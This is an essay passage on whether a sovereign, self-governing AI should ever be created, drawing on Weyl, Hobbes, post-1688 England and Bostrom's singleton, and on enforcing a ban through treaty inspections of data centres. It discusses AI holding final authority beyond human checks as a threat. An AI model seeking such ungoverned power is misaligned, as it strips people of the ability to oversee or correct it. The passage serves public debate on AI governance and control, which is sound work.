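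Weyl's emphasis on common knowledge suits the problem of manufactured consent well. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows that everybody else knows it, as happens when a child laughs at the naked emperor. A tool that showed people how many others shared their doubts would make it harder for the prince's radio station to persuade each doubter that she was alone. But his argument is about what engineers should build, and some may build tools that do the opposite. The long history of corporations and churches is also a poor guide to whether people could live safely with an AI that governed by itself. A corporation is made of people who can resign or talk to a newspaper and who think no faster than outsiders, and such an AI would have none of these weaknesses.

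If no design gives a sovereign AI reliable rivals, the simplest remedy is not to create a sovereign AI. Different groups would continue to control powerful AIs, and no AI would have final authority. The best argument for this is that a world with several powers can unite under one AI later, if people come to know enough to trust it, whereas uniting under the wrong one may be irreversible.

Hobbes would have objected that "powers divided mutually destroy each other." England after 1688 is some evidence against him. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it, yet together they governed the country and fought a war. But they shared one country and needed each other's cooperation. Separate states with superintelligent AIs might not need each other's cooperation, and preventing war between such states was Bostrom's main reason for taking a singleton seriously.

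A ban also has to hold everywhere and permanently. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody would build a sovereign AI anyway, the chance of it happening within fifty years would be about 64 per cent. Governments could lower the yearly risk by inspecting one another's data centres, much as they inspect nuclear sites, and several powers could do this by treaty without setting up a world authority. They would have to agree to this before one of them was far enough ahead to refuse.
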